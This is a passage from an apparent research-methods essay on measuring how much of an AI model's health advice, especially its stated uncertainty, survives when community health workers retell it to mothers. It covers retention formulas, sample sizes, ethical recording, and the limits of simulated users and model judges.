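5. Other mothers from the area, chosen at random, hear either the original answer or one worker's retelling.
6. Each mother says what she believes and what she would do.

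Mothers who can't read need to hear the original, so a fluent speaker has to record a careful translation of it in the local dialect. If the translator drops a "probably", the original will seem less informative than it was, and the workers will seem to have lost less information than they did. A second translator who hasn't seen the original should therefore translate the recording back into Hindi to check that the hedges are still there.

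Recordings let several mothers judge the same retelling, but the mothers can't ask the worker anything. A smaller group should hear the worker in person and be able to ask questions. If those mothers understand the uncertainty better, their questions are recovering some of what the worker first left out.

Tests of farming advice may need a second retelling, with an extension agent explaining the answer to a lead farmer, who then explains it to neighbours. Testing a third group of listeners after the first retelling would show which retelling lost more information.

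Mothers should know that the child is invented, and nobody should vary the stated reliability of advice about a real patient. During real visits, researchers can still compare two honest ways of presenting the same answer.

### Calculating retention

Retention compares how much a change in the original message moves the two groups of listeners:

retention = effect on people who hear retellings ÷ effect on people who hear originals

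Researchers calculate it once for level and once for reliability. With the rounded effects that Graeber and colleagues report, in standard deviations, this gives:

level: 0.88 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.64

reliability: 0.12 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.10

(Their unrounded results give 0.66 and 0.09.) If a second retelling did exactly as well as the first, and independently of it, the chain would keep the product of the two:

level: 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41

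reliability: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Real chains will differ from this, partly because some links lose more detail than others. An extension agent can reread the model's answer, but a lead farmer usually has only the agent's words. In Malawi, most of the loss of detail about pit planting happened before lead farmers taught anyone.

The links also aren't independent, because a caveat that one person finds memorable will probably stick with the next person too. Suppose half of all caveats have a 90% chance of surviving each retelling, and the other half have a 10% chance. Average retention over one link is 0.5, so multiplying would predict 0.25 after two links. The true figure is (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.41, and nearly all the surviving caveats are the memorable ones. A chain can therefore keep more caveats than multiplying predicts if some are easy to remember. It can also keep fewer, for example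 if the lead farmer earns a reward when neighbours adopt the method.

Choosing between formats by retention, the share of an effect that survives retelling, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that, in the old format, switching from a tentative answer to a sure one moves beliefs by 0.5 standard deviations among direct listeners and by 0.2 among mothers who hear the answer from a worker. In a new format with clearer odds, the figures are 1.2 and 0.3. Retention falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but mothers who hear the new format from a worker learn more about how reliable the answer is. A programme should therefore choose the format that leaves mothers best informed, as measured by a proper scoring rule where the outcome is known. Retention is more useful for finding where information is lost.

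Retention also doesn't measure whether the model was right. If the model is overconfident and every worker repeats its output exactly, retention is 1 and the mothers become overconfident too.

### What to measure

The first measure is whether the worker said the caveat aloud. Coders should look for something specific, such as the instruction about drinking. Judges disagreed about how many of the retold forecasts mentioned reliability, and a question as broad as "Did she express uncertainty?" would probably cause similar disagreement.

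Researchers can next test whether mothers can tell a sure case from an unsure one. Each mother can put beans on a plate to show how likely she thinks the illness is and how likely the advice is to be right. Researchers then pair a mother who heard a nearly certain answer with one who heard a guess, and check which mother rated the advice as more reliable. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the effects in the forecast experiments imply that the listener to the more reliable speaker gave the higher rating in about 80% of pairs when listeners heard the original and 53% when they heard a retelling. Chance would give 50%.

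The test should also show whether a mother knows when to seek help. Asking "What would make you take her to the clinic?" is better than asking whether the worker explained when to go, since many English patients remembered advice their doctor had never given. Finally, researchers should record what the mother would do. If the child is invented, she can only state a choice, such as whether she would spend money on a trip tonight. On real visits, researchers can check whether families went to the clinic when the agreed sign appeared.

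Researchers should also ask the worker how sure she thought the model was, but only after she has finished explaining. Asking earlier would remind her to mention it. Her answer helps locate the loss:

| What the worker believed | What she told the mother | What the mother understood | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was sure | No doubt | No doubt | The wording of the answer, or how the phone displayed it |
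| The model was unsure | No doubt | No doubt | Nothing reminded her, or she had a reason to leave it out |
| The model was unsure | The doubt | No doubt | Words or numbers that the mother could not use |

Coders also need to know whether the worker counted the child's breaths, since that could have resolved the doubt.

### How many people, and at what cost

The less information survives retelling, the more people a study needs to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people. Detecting the effect of reliability on people who heard the original forecasts (1.18 standard deviations) would take about 12 people per group. Detecting the effect that survived retelling (0.12) would take about 1,100 per group.

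A programme would more often want to know whether a new format, such as an answer with a line for the worker to read aloud, works better than the existing one. Suppose the new format raised the surviving effect from 0.12 to 0.50. Detecting this increase would take roughly 870 mothers in four groups of about 217, one for each combination of format and reliability.

If five mothers listen to each retelling, their answers will be similar because they heard the same worker. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of listeners per retelling and ρ is how closely their answers agree. If ρ is 0.1, the test needs 1.4 times as many mothers, or about 1,220, and 244 retellings.

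That is large but not unrealistic, since Menon and colleagues planned to recruit 100 Rwandan health workers and record 800 consultations. Interviewing 1,220 mothers in their villages would cost far more than scoring the retellings. Rutunda and colleagues paid linguists about $1.13 to check the transcript of each health worker's question, and expert evaluators $9.17 per assessment. At those rates, checking and grading 244 retellings would cost about $2,500, though a retelling may be longer than a question.

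Expert grading is too expensive for everyday monitoring. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate the researchers paid. A chain test therefore makes more sense when a programme adopts a new model or changes its format.

### Recording families without harming them

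Home visits are the most realistic setting for recording a retelling, but they are also where it is hardest to do ethically. In Menon and colleagues' plan, the health worker explains the study, asks the patient for written consent, and afterwards asks how comfortable the patient felt about the recording. A family that depends on her may find it hard to refuse or complain, so someone else should ask these questions and read the consent form aloud to people who can't read it.

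The Rwandan plan excludes emergencies and places where recording isn't possible. For patients aged 12 to 18, it requires both a guardian's consent and the patient's own agreement. In a crowded home, relatives who walk in may be recorded without having agreed to it. A recording about contraception could put a woman at risk if her family heard it. For such topics, invented cases are safer than real visits.

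The recordings could harm workers too. A supervisor who hears that a worker left out a warning may blame her, although most people who retold forecasts made similar omissions. Workers who expect punishment may recite every caveat while the recorder is running and go back to their usual explanations the next day.

Researchers can reduce this risk by not sharing individual recordings with supervisors and by reporting results only for groups. They should also assign answer formats to workers at random. If similar workers pass on 30% of the warnings with one format and 70% with another, retraining the first group would be the wrong remedy. Anyone who gives individual feedback should first check whether a busy person would find the warning where it appeared in the answer.

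### Can a model play the worker or the mother?

Simulation is much cheaper than interviewing people, since a developer can have one model retell an answer and another react to it thousands of times. But simulated users have matched real ones poorly in several other tasks, and their errors are biased in ways that matter for relayed use.

In the Oxford study, the simulated patients did better than real people and varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The cases in which they most often named a relevant condition were also different from those in which real people did, so a developer who used them to find the hardest cases would have picked the wrong ones.

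*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers who asked an AI agent to change or return orders. Replacing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The agent succeeded with 31% of Americans on tasks where it always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39% of Americans on tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real results was 13 points for white speakers of standard American English and 19 for Indians. All the participants spoke English well, so the gap could be wider for someone who speaks a rural dialect of Hindi and can't read.

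The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions. A simulated mother with the same habits might ask "Are you sure?", which real people rarely do, and so learn of a doubt that a real mother would never hear about. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and similarly found that the simulators cooperated too readily, showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users, and gave more positive feedback.

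*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares how simulated users and people respond to hedges. The human results come from an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Depending on the subject, they relied on 83% to 90% of strongly worded answers and 6% to 15% of weakly worded ones. One small model simulating a user relied on no answers, while another relied on 66% to 93% of the weakly worded ones. The best of the larger models missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average.

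Another of the larger models ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, although its rates were about 31 points off. Simulation might therefore show that people will rely more on one wording than another without showing how much more. Wang and Hu caution against using it even for that. However, they tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

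None of these studies had a model play someone who retells advice. For now, simulated workers are most useful for finding obvious faults. If a simulated worker always leaves out the clinic warning when explaining an answer in two sentences, the developer should try rewriting the answer before testing it with people. A good result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because a simulated worker remembers far more than a real worker does.

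### Actors and automatic scoring

In a role-play, real workers receive the model's answer and explain it to an actor who plays the mother, a step that models imitate badly. This shows what workers remember, how they translate it and what they say when the mother objects. Sehgal and colleagues used calls from an actor to find that ASHAs were denying side effects. But an actor who knows the script can't show what a mother would have understood, and workers may explain things differently to a stranger on the phone than to a neighbour.

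Actors can also play the worker, giving real mothers the flat, vague and trimmed retellings word for word so that researchers can compare what the mothers would do. This is a cheap way to find out which wording works, but it doesn't show whether workers would use it. Together, the two kinds of role-play cover both halves of the chain, but they leave out the effects of payments, long-standing trust and nearby relatives.

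Software could transcribe the recordings, and a model could check the transcripts for caveats. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models as judges of answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. The best one matched human experts on only 4 of 11 criteria, and combining several judges added just one more. Some judges were consistently too harsh and others too lenient, and they did much worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Checking for one specific instruction should be easier than grading a whole medical answer, but speech recognition adds errors. Local speakers should therefore check a random sample in every language.

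Even a perfect transcript can't show what the listener understood. People who heard retold forecasts missed most of the information about reliability, even when the retelling mentioned it. A programme that scores only transcripts might therefore count a rise in spoken caveats as progress when it made no difference to families.

Once a service is running, someone other than the worker could phone a few families each week and ask what would make them go to the clinic. Comparing their replies with the model's logged answers would catch some serious losses of information at little cost. This check would miss families without a phone, and it couldn't separate what the worker left out from what the family forgot.
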